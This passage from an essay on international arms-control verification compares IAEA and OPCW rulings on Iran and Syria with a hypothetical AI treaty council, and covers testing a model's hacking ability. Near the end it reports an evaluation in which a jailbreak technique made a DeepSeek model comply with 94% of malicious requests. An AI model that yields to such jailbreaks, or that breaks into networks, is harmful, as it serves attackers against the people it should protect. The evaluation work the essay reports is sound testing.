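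The bombing stopped the investigation. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In a September IAEA document with the same title as the resolution, Grossi reported that inspectors had entered none of Iran's safeguarded sites since 13 June except the Bushehr power plant. He wrote that the agency could offer no conclusion about Iran's nuclear programme without full inspections.

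Besides the old traces, the inspectors now had a more urgent concern, because they could no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press story *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026).

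Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Two months later Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full cooperation, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had already called the agreement void, so the inspectors probably lost little because of the vote.

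By then, UN sanctions had returned through a procedure that did not depend on the Board. Under the terms attached to the 2015 agreement, they would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Only 4 of its 15 members voted to keep them off in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Russia and China have contested the procedure, and Britain has rejected their objections.

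On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore Iran's continued failure to remedy its non-compliance. It noted that inspectors could draw no conclusion even about uranium that Iran had previously declared. In the resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board recalled its non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025 and made no new one. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to the June 2026 meeting.

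The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 countries abstaining. One other member could not vote because it was behind on its dues.

Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, added that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible" because of the American and Israeli strikes.

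Iran has some reason to complain about the politics, because the United States bombed the sites and then co-sponsored resolutions criticising Iran for not letting inspectors check its nuclear material. But the Statute deliberately gives the ruling to governments, and Iran doesn't deny that it kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. More measurements would not settle whether the bombing excuses that, because it is a question about Iran's obligations. The bombing also cannot excuse the conduct behind the original finding, which took place in the six years before the attack.

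The report to the Security Council may have little effect. Al-Monitor (2026) described it as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. In October the Arms Control Association also thought the council was unlikely to act.

### Ruling on a refusal

North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 are the clearest cases of the Board ruling on a failure to cooperate. In the other five cases, it ruled that countries had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. It never had to find that a country had built a weapon or diverted material to one.

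The Syrian case suggests why the Board might prefer to rule on whether a state cooperated. Israel had destroyed the suspected reactor, and Syria had razed what was left and declined to show inspectors the debris. The agency concluded from the remaining evidence that the building was very likely a reactor, and the Board based its finding on that inference. Only 17 governors voted for the finding, the fewest for any of the seven. Regional politics or other factors could explain the low vote, but reluctant governments can dispute an inference more easily than a refusal to cooperate.

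A refusal is easier to establish because the inspectors witnessed it. They asked to see a site on a certain date and the government said no. Treating the refusal as a breach also stops a country from escaping a ruling by hiding the evidence.

An AI council could use the same approach. Suppose B's company keeps a second model on its own servers, and A claims the model crosses the limit. The treaty requires B to let inspectors test the model and read its usage records. If B refuses, the council can rule against B without settling the arguments about tools, budgets or benchmarks.

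B will be tempted to refuse access whenever the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for having a forbidden model. The simplest answer is to keep the model out of use until B gives access, so that B gains nothing by refusing.

Ruling on cooperation helps only when the accused controls evidence that the inspectors need. It would not resolve A's original complaint, which concerns an open-weight model that A already has. Even if B handed over every log and answered every question, the council would still have to decide whether the model can break into a well-defended network.

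A refusal may also reveal little about the model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the second model is over the limit, and that governments refuse access 80% of the time when a model is over and 20% of the time when it isn't. After a refusal, the chance that the model is over rises to 63% (0.24 / 0.38). But AI companies have innocent reasons to keep inspectors away from their weights and trade secrets. If governments refused 60% of the time when a model wasn't over the limit, the chance would rise only to 36% (0.24 / 0.66). Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, but turned out after the 2003 invasion to have no active nuclear weapons programme. The council should therefore treat the refusal as a breach in itself, without claiming to know what the model can do.

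A could exploit such a rule by demanding so much access that any government would refuse. The treaty should list what inspectors may ask for, how quickly the state must provide it, and which excuses are acceptable. Some cases will still be hard to judge. Blix once said that if one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car delayed his inspectors, it was an accident, but that two or three on the same trip might be serious.

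Copying Article 19 word for word would be a mistake. Inspectors can count and measure the uranium a country has declared, but no evaluation can yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the council could act whenever its inspectors were "not able to verify" that a model was below the limit, it could act against almost any model, and the majority would choose which ones. A safer clause would apply only when a state had stopped inspectors from running the agreed tests under the agreed conditions.

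## How the OPCW decides a contested case

The OPCW's members have had to decide whether a country used a weapon, which the IAEA's Board has never had to do. In 2020 they ruled on a report that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine and sarin, a nerve agent, on a Syrian town in 2017. The government of Bashar al-Assad denied it and refused to work with the investigators. Members took more than three years to rule, partly because they first had to argue over who was allowed to name an attacker.

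### Who votes, and how the votes count

The Technical Secretariat investigates contested cases, but only member states vote on them. The Executive Council's 41 states handle cases between the annual meetings of the Conference of the States Parties, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The council can demand that a state correct a violation. If the state doesn't, Article XII of the convention lets the Conference restrict or suspend its rights. Either body can also take a grave case to the United Nations.

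The Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties both look for consensus first. If that fails on a matter of substance, the Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference needs only two-thirds of the states "present and voting", so abstentions don't count. According to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, the chair must wait 24 hours after a state asks for a vote and use the time to seek consensus. A state that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the Conference accepts that it could not pay.

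Members held three main votes on Syria.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, June 2018: create a team to name attackers | 82 | 24 | 27 | 71 |
| Council, July 2020: demand that Syria comply | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| Conference, April 2021: suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

The council's rule is much stricter than the IAEA Board's. Under the council's rule, the Board would need 24 of its 35 votes, and three of its five contested findings of non-compliance would have failed on the votes cast: Iran in 2005 (22 votes), Syria in 2011 (17) and Iran in 2025 (19). The Conference could hardly use such a rule, because it would need 129 yes votes and only 136 states took part in the April 2021 vote, including those that abstained.

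### Naming the attacker

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack killed 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. By 2016 it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision, according to Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria*. But reports of chemical attacks continued.

In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which the Security Council endorsed. The mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, which probably made it easier for Russia, Assad's main ally, to accept. By early 2022 it had investigated 80 allegations and found that chemical weapons had been used, or likely had been, in 20 cases.

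The mission sometimes reached no conclusion, as in October 2020 with an alleged attack on Aleppo that Syria and Russia had themselves reported. Investigators had asked for evidence from a team of Russian specialists and for interviews with its members, but were refused both on grounds of "military secrecy", according to McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*.

In August 2015, the Security Council gave the job of naming attackers to a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. It rechecked the mission's reports, corrected some findings, and blamed Syria for four attacks and the armed group Islamic State for two. The four included the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. After the mechanism blamed Syria for that attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in November 2017.

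No member has a veto in the OPCW's Conference. At a special session in June 2018, members voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team inside the Technical Secretariat. The team could name those responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had established took place, unless the joint mechanism had already reported on them. Of the seven attacks it had covered by January 2026, the team attributed six to Syrian forces and one to Islamic State.

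The team has no authority to find a state in non-compliance. The OPCW (2026) calls its factual findings "intrinsically different" from legal findings, which it leaves to the member states and to courts. In practice, the factual findings left members little to decide in Syria's case. The convention forbids any use of chemical weapons, so a member who accepts that Syria's air force dropped sarin has more or less accepted that Syria broke the treaty. A and B's council would have more to decide, such as what counts as "well-defended".

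### Sarin with a traceable ingredient

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that a Syrian Su-22 jet dropped a sarin bomb on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people; that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital on 25 March, affecting at least 30; and that a Su-22 dropped another sarin bomb on 30 March, affecting at least 60.

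Syria made its sarin by a *binary* process, which mixes two ingredients shortly before use, and the OPCW had kept samples from the declared stockpile after overseeing its destruction. Impurities vary with the way a chemical was made, so chemists could compare sarin from the attacks with sarin made from Syria's own ingredient. *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020) describes the match as a "unique chemical signature". The investigators were more cautious, calling the results "consistent with" sarin made from the Syrian stockpile and noting "significant similarities" to samples from Khan Shaykhun.

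Chemical analysis could link the sarin to Syria's stockpile but could not show who had dropped it, since someone might have stolen the ingredient, so the team also needed evidence about the aircraft. It traced both sarin flights to Shayrat airbase and the helicopter to the base at Hama. The opposition had no air force. The team judged that attacks of this kind required orders from the highest levels, but could not establish exactly who had given them.

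The team reached each of these conclusions on "reasonable grounds to believe", a standard that requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. Other international fact-finding bodies also use it. It is lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard used in many criminal courts, and the OPCW does not express it as a probability. Two careful states could therefore apply the standard to the same file and disagree about whether the evidence meets it.

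The council had some protection against wrongly finding Syria in breach, because one real attack would be enough for a breach. If each of the three findings had a 30% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be less than 3% (0.3³ = 0.027). But the errors probably were not independent, because the same team used the same methods for all three findings, and a mistake in one could recur in the others.

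### From a demand to a suspension

Forty delegations proposed that the council act on the report. On 9 July 2020 the proposal got 29 votes, one more than it needed. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against it, as AFP's *Syria condemned at chemical warfare watchdog over sarin attacks* (2020) reported. India, Pakistan and South Africa were among the nine that abstained. If two of the 29 had also abstained, the proposal would have failed with 27 votes for and 3 against.

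The council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The council also told the Secretariat to inspect the Shayrat and Hama airbases twice a year. After 89 days Syria had submitted nothing. On 14 October the Director-General, Fernando Arias, reported that Syria had not met the council's demands.

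Because of the deadline, the Conference had an easier question to decide than the council did. Even states that doubted the report on Ltamenah could see that Syria had not answered, much as the IAEA's governors could see that North Korea had not opened its waste sites.

On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation. It had never suspended a member's rights before, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). Britain's ambassador called the decision "a measured response". Syria still had to declare its weapons and accept inspections, and it could attend meetings. Reuters (2026) described the suspension as largely symbolic.

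The 87 states in favour made up 85% of those voting yes or no, but only 45% of the membership. Viet Nam pointed out that more states were not "present and voting" (91) than had voted yes (87), according to the United Nations' *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility*. The Western group voted 28 to 0 with one abstention, while the African group voted 11 to 1 with 16 abstentions.

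Opposition had nevertheless shrunk since 2018, from 24 votes to 15. The Trench shows that only two states had changed sides, Botswana and the Philippines, which both moved from no to yes. Another eight former opponents abstained. Those abstentions made the decision easier to pass under the Conference's rule, but in the council they would have had the same effect as votes against.

### The dispute over Douma

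The suspension did not depend on the OPCW's most disputed investigation, which concerned the deaths of dozens of people on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there.

The mission did not say who was responsible. But the case depended on how two yellow gas cylinders had ended up at two apartment buildings. If they had fallen from the air, the attacker was almost certainly the government or an ally. If someone had carried them in, the opposition might have staged the scene, as Syria and Russia maintained. Determining how the cylinders got there would practically identify the attacker, even though that was outside the mission's mandate.

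"Engineering Assessment of Two Cylinders Observed at the Douma Incident", an internal document leaked in May 2019, judged it more probable that people had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Another inspector complained that managers' edits to an early draft of the OPCW's report overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted it. The evidence consisted of traces of chlorinated compounds that might have come from something as ordinary as bleach.

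The OPCW opened an inquiry into the leak. Its investigators interviewed 29 people and reported in February 2020 that two former officials, "Inspector A" and "Inspector B", had committed serious breaches of confidentiality. The investigators described the engineering assessment as a personal document that Inspector A had written without authorisation and from incomplete information. Inspector A had stopped supporting the mission seven months before its final report, and most of the investigative work took place in those months. Arias denied that the two were whistle-blowers and said they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

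The inquiry found that the assessment's author had not seen most of the later work, which is a good reason to give the assessment less weight. But the inquiry did not show that the engineering analysis of the hole in the roof was wrong, and the author's breach of confidentiality rules does not show that either.

Governments took the dispute to the Security Council. Ian Henderson, a former Secretariat staff member, gave his account of the investigation by video at an informal meeting that Russia called in January 2020. That October, Russia proposed that José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, brief the Council. Member states had removed Bustani in 2002, and six Western members objected that he had left the OPCW long before the war in Syria. The proposal received three votes in favor, six against and six abstentions, so Russia's ambassador read Bustani's statement aloud instead.

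The Investigation and Identification Team began investigating the Douma attack in January 2021 and reported two years later. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the team concluded, again on reasonable grounds, that at least one helicopter of an elite Syrian unit had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The team also investigated the claim that the attack was staged and found nothing concrete to support it.

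This is the better evidence, because it comes from a longer investigation whose team could consider the earlier objections. However, the team belongs to the organisation whose work the inspectors had criticised, so this was not an outside review. Nobody can now re-examine the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that a military attack the previous month had destroyed them, at a different site from the one where inspectors had last seen them. The Secretariat had told Syria not to open, move or alter them without its written consent. How managers treated the early objections also remains in dispute, and later findings about the helicopter cannot resolve that dispute.

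### Mandate and custody

Russia and Syria rejected all of the team's work and disputed the OPCW's authority to create it. Russia said that creating the team violated both the convention and the UN Charter, and China also considered it beyond the convention's mandate. They argue that members agreed to an organisation that verifies disarmament, and that a majority cannot turn it into one that assigns blame.

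In its 2018 decision, the Conference answered that Article VIII gives it the power to oversee the convention and review compliance. Under an annex to the convention, inspectors who investigate an alleged use are also to report anything that might identify the weapon's origin, and the decision uses similar words. These provisions seem broad enough to support a team that reports facts and leaves the ruling to governments, but they do not plainly provide for one that names perpetrators. No court has ruled on the question, so in effect the states that wanted the team also decided that it was legal.

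The complaint about who had custody of the evidence deserves more attention. After the team blamed Syria in April 2021 for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, Russia's representative told the Security Council that investigators had never visited the site, and that the White Helmets, a rescue organisation that worked in opposition areas, had gathered the evidence and supplied half the witnesses. He recalled a former OPCW spokesman saying that the organisation would never test samples its own inspectors had not collected.

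Some states outside the main camps had related doubts. Niger regretted that the team had no access to the sites, and India said the report fell short of an impartial, evidence-based investigation. Estonia and others replied that they had full confidence in the OPCW's work, but this did little to answer the question about samples.

A better reply is that Syria itself had kept the investigators away. It refused to cooperate with the team or to share the material behind its claim that terrorists had staged the Saraqib attack. In 2021 it also denied a visa to a member of the separate team checking its weapons declaration, and that team's next round of talks did not take place that year. If a missing site visit made a finding worthless, any accused government could defeat an investigation by keeping investigators out.

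The team's report on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 shows how investigators try to work around a gap in the record. The OPCW did not receive the remains of the cylinder until 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack. No seal could show what had happened to it in the meantime, so the team looked for signs that would be hard to fake. Specialists measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint, and studied how the brass valve had lost zinc. They then compared the results with the ways someone might have staged the scene.

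The team combined this chemical evidence with 53 witness statements, satellite images and computer models. Agreement among independent kinds of evidence can make up for a weakness in one of them. But somebody has to judge how independent they are, and a hostile government won't accept the team's judgement. A and B avoid this argument because B's model is open-weight.

### What access has shown since Assad fell

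Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and by October 2025 the Secretariat had a continuous presence in Damascus again. Its teams visited eight undeclared locations with possible links to the weapons programme and took 15 samples from three of them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Interviews with former weapons experts supported the Secretariat's earlier view that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme.

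In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at newly opened sites (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August, OPCW teams verified that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW believes there were about 100 more (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

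These discoveries settle the old argument over whether Syria's declaration was complete. In 2020, inspectors had found an undeclared chemical warfare agent in storage containers, and Syria's explanation had not satisfied them. The discoveries support the findings about attacks only indirectly. A government that hid bombs may well have used some, but finding hidden bombs doesn't show which weapons were used on Ltamenah.

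The Kafr Zeita report, published in January 2026, is more direct evidence. It was the team's first investigation with full access to the country and with documents from the Syrian authorities. The team attributed the attack to an air force helicopter from Hama airbase, which fits its earlier reports. The new government has a reason to confirm its predecessor's guilt, as Romania's did in 1992, so physical evidence should count for more than official cooperation.

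The OPCW has announced nothing that contradicts an earlier attribution. But it is still reassessing the whole programme, and as of March 2026 it had not yet reported on 16 further incidents. Its March progress report mentions no new work on Douma.

The OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The proposal had 66 co-sponsors besides Qatar, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

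Syria had not met the original condition for regaining its rights. The 2021 decision required the Director-General to report that Syria had completed everything the council demanded in 2020. Ten days before the council's decision, 19 of the 26 issues with Syria's declaration were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The Conference had relaxed the condition in November 2025 by letting the council decide "taking into account any progress made". In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference added that the decision set no precedent.

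That seems a sensible result, since the alternative was to keep punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's missing records. But members reached it by replacing a fixed test with their own discretion. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to agree on how a state regains its rights, and who may waive the conditions, before anyone knows which state will benefit.

### Splitting the question in an AI case

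Separating what happened from who was responsible delayed the political fight over Syria but did not prevent it. Russia at first tolerated the mission, which named nobody, but vetoed renewing the joint mechanism after it had blamed Syria. Russia later attacked the mission's findings too, accusing the mission of "outright fudging" over Douma.

The delay had some value because it gave investigators time to collect evidence. The Kafr Zeita cylinder was in OPCW storage for more than eight years before a team said who had dropped it. But the council ruled about 39 months after the Ltamenah attacks, and an AI model that stays competitive for six months would be obsolete long before a ruling that slow.

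A and B would gain less from such a split. The Fact-Finding Mission could report that someone had used chlorine without naming a government, but a test report on B's model necessarily identifies B. B will therefore contest the first finding as hard as it would contest a ruling. The treaty should settle the testers' mandate in advance, so that B can't spend the first year of a case arguing that they were never validly authorized.

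The split makes more sense after a real attack by an unknown AI system. If one breaks into a hospital's network, experts could first establish how it got in and whether a human was directing it, and later try to identify the model. If the model is open-weight, investigators might prove that it came from B's company without learning who ran it or where, because anyone could have downloaded it, trained it further and run it. The treaty would have to say whether B is responsible for what others do with copies of the model.

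## Keeping technical findings credible when states have a stake in them

In both Vienna and The Hague, experts report the facts and governments rule on them. This works only if governments can't easily dismiss findings they dislike by calling the experts somebody's agents. Governments usually try to, as when Iran called its case politicised and Russia made similar charges over Douma. B would do the same with any test report that went against its model, so the treaty has to make the charge hard to sustain.

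### Can experts settle the facts on their own?

The traditional view is that technical findings can stay credible if the people who produce them are independent and follow methods fixed in advance. A sample of plutonium has the same composition whoever analyses it, and governments can then argue about the consequences. Separating the findings from the decision also makes it clear whom to blame. If the IAEA's Board lets an ally off, the governors are responsible, not the inspectors. Findlay supports this division and wants the agency's staff to protect their "apolitical, neutral, and technical reputation".

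After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA stopped relying mainly on audits of declared material and began to evaluate each country as a whole. According to Weichselbraun's *Constituting the International Nuclear Order* (2016), some member states objected that such qualitative judgments could become political and insisted on an "objective, technical" basis. *From Accountants to Detectives* (Weichselbraun, 2020) describes the agency's problem as a tension between effectiveness and credibility. Inspectors who work like detectives may find more, but their reports look less like neutral measurements.

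Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, doubts that experts can neatly separate facts from policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientists who advise American regulators on chemicals and drugs. They could not settle the science before policy questions arose, because deciding how much evidence was enough was partly a policy choice. Their advice held up best when scientists and officials negotiated the boundary between their jobs and exposed the result to criticism. Jasanoff called the goal "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that is scientifically respectable and good enough to act on.

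Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who spent 18 months doing fieldwork in and around the IAEA, found that even the agency's metal seals involve judgment. Inspectors use about 22,000 of them a year to show whether anyone has opened a door or container, Weichselbraun writes in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*. Technicians scratch the inside of each seal by hand, photograph the scratches, and check them against the photograph when the seal comes back. A seal costs up to $40, of which only $3 is for the metal and the rest is for this kind of handling.

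Interpreting a seal check takes judgment, even though the result looks like a simple yes or no. A worker may have hit the seal with equipment, or the inspector may have tied a bad knot, and somebody has to decide how much that matters. The inspector considers what the seal was protecting, looks at camera footage and, if a lot of nuclear material is involved, counts it again.

Governments can also react differently to the same act. When Iran removed seals from centrifuge equipment in 2004, the agency said it could no longer monitor that work effectively, yet there was so little outcry that an Iranian diplomat involved left the episode out of a later account. In August 2005 Iran removed seals at a uranium plant, where the agency could still monitor the work. This time the Board held an emergency meeting, and the next month it found Iran in non-compliance. Between the two episodes, Iran had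 agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend the work, so diplomats saw the second removal as a broken promise. Weichselbraun concludes that technicians can make a signal clear but diplomats still negotiate its meaning.

That example is less damaging to the traditional view than it seems, because nobody disputed that Iran had removed the seals, and interpreting its intentions was the governments' job. The search for undeclared activities is a harder case because inspectors themselves have to guess what a country might do. In an interview, *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Ballesteros, 2020), Weichselbraun explained that the agency chose to look for *plausible* routes to a bomb, giving priority to the fastest, because looking for every *possible* route was too broad a task. But some countries had surprised the agency by using technologies it considered inefficient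 or outdated. Inspectors know they can never prove that a country has no undeclared activities, and Weichselbraun found them more comfortable with that doubt than diplomats were.

The Director General also decides what the Board reads. By one account in Findlay, Hans Blix did not interfere in the drafting of reports on non-compliance, because he had consulted widely beforehand. Mohamed ElBaradei asked for early drafts and adjusted the language. Former inspector Olli Heinonen complained that this gave guilty countries time to fix the problem. Another former official, Tariq Rauf, said that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report and was right to make the inspectors justify their recommendations. Findlay sees a common cultural clash between technical staff, who want to report the facts regardless of the political results, and managers, who have to think about the whole organisation.

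Neither view is right about every kind of finding. Politics can have little effect on a finding such as "The model copied the marked file from 70 of 500 networks", once everyone has agreed on the networks, but it can have a large effect on one such as "The model can break into well-defended networks". Between these are decisions that only testers can make, such as whether to discard a run in which a computer crashed. B will want to know who made them and why.

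### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after almost four years away. The United States and Britain suspected that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and two pieces of evidence seemed to support them. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which might have been parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Documents also described a purchase of uranium from Niger.

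SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an insider's account, says that inspectors had investigated identical tubes in the 1990s and that Iraq already had thousands of them. Democracy Now!'s *US UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003) reported that the IAEA's experts concluded the new tubes were for rockets, as Iraq had said.

On 27 January 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council in an interim report that, after 139 inspections at about 106 locations, his staff had found no banned nuclear work in buildings Iraq had put up or altered in the previous four years, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records that President George W. Bush cited the uranium claim in his State of the Union address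 the next day.

ElBaradei returned to the Security Council on 7 March and said that the Niger documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them "unfounded", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The United Nations reported that in three months of inspections, his staff had found no sign that Iraq had revived its programme, tried to import uranium since 1990, or tried to import tubes for centrifuges. They were still investigating some magnets.

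Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, nevertheless repeated the claim about the tubes to the Security Council that day. Four days later the CIA agreed with ElBaradei about the Niger documents. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee later criticised the CIA for not obtaining and examining the documents until well after they became available. Analysts at the State Department had thought since October 2002 that the documents were probably fake. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, and the Americans found no active nuclear weapons programme.

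This is good evidence for the traditional view. The inspectors reached the right answer against the wishes of the most powerful member state, and that state's own intelligence service came to agree with them about the Niger documents within a week.

ElBaradei's broader conclusion was easier to doubt, because it rested on inspectors finding nothing. Suppose an official was 80% sure that Iraq had a programme, and thought inspectors would miss a real one 30% of the time. After they found nothing, the official should still have put the chance at about 55% (0.24 / 0.44), even while trusting the inspectors completely. Such caution had some basis, since the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But it didn't justify continuing to cite the tubes, because the inspectors had examined that evidence and found a better explanation for it.

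The agency's independence protected its finding but could not make anyone act on it. A treaty can make a finding harder to ignore, for example by requiring any state that rejects it to publish its reasons and its own evidence.

### Inspectors on loan

The UN's inspectors in Iraq had a weaker claim to independence in the 1990s. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Findlay notes that the Council seems to have relied on intelligence for its view that Iraq had sought nuclear weapons, since its resolution cited reports "in the hands of Member States". The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

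UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from governments and depended on those governments for intelligence. It also listened to Iraqi communications to learn where officials were hiding evidence. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to collect intelligence for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied having let any country use it for spying. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and after the reports many other governments believed it.

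A rule limiting the purposes for which intelligence could be collected would have been hard-pressed to prevent this, because the security services that protected Saddam Hussein also helped to hide his weapons programmes. The same intercepted call could help an inspector find documents and a foreign air force find Saddam. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. This ended the formal conflict of having two employers, though inspectors could still be loyal to their home countries.

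An AI inspectorate would face a similar temptation. A tester who spends two weeks inside B's data centre to check one model could learn a great deal that A's intelligence service would like to know about B's chips, security and next model.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

States can also put pressure on the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation, a year before it was due to end. Less than two years later, the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale.

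Bustani refused, and in March 2002 the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 states voted for it, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes. The United States then called for a special session of all the member states, where abstentions don't count. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 states in favor were 87% of those voting for or against, but fewer than half of the 98 that took part.

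Bustani has long said that Washington wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there before the war. He also alleged that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

He took his case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges disagreed, because ending an official's term early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political.

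The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled in July 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It wrote that if member states could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, the organisation's officials would be vulnerable to "pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the accused had been able to defend themselves before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the decision to dismiss him gave no reason beyond a lack of confidence in him. The tribunal could rule on these grounds without deciding whether the United States had made the threat, or why it wanted him gone.

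Bustani received his pay up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and planned to give it to the OPCW's work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

The judgment did little to deter a repeat, because the organisation paid the damages and the cost fell on all its members, including the seven that had voted to keep him. Such cases can also take much longer. In February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads who had lost their posts soon after March 2021 (Kanth, 2026, *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*).

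### When the tester works for a competitor

Most of the leading public testers of AI models have less protection than Bustani had, because they are part of national governments. CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear from the report that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

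The findings in the same release were more specific:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less money.
- With a common trick for getting around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
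- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick's boast doesn't show that any of these numbers is wrong. Other evaluators have found that later DeepSeek models trail the best American ones, though they disagree about by how much. Rerunning the tests would help settle doubts about the scores, but DeepSeek can't rerun the ones that use private benchmarks.

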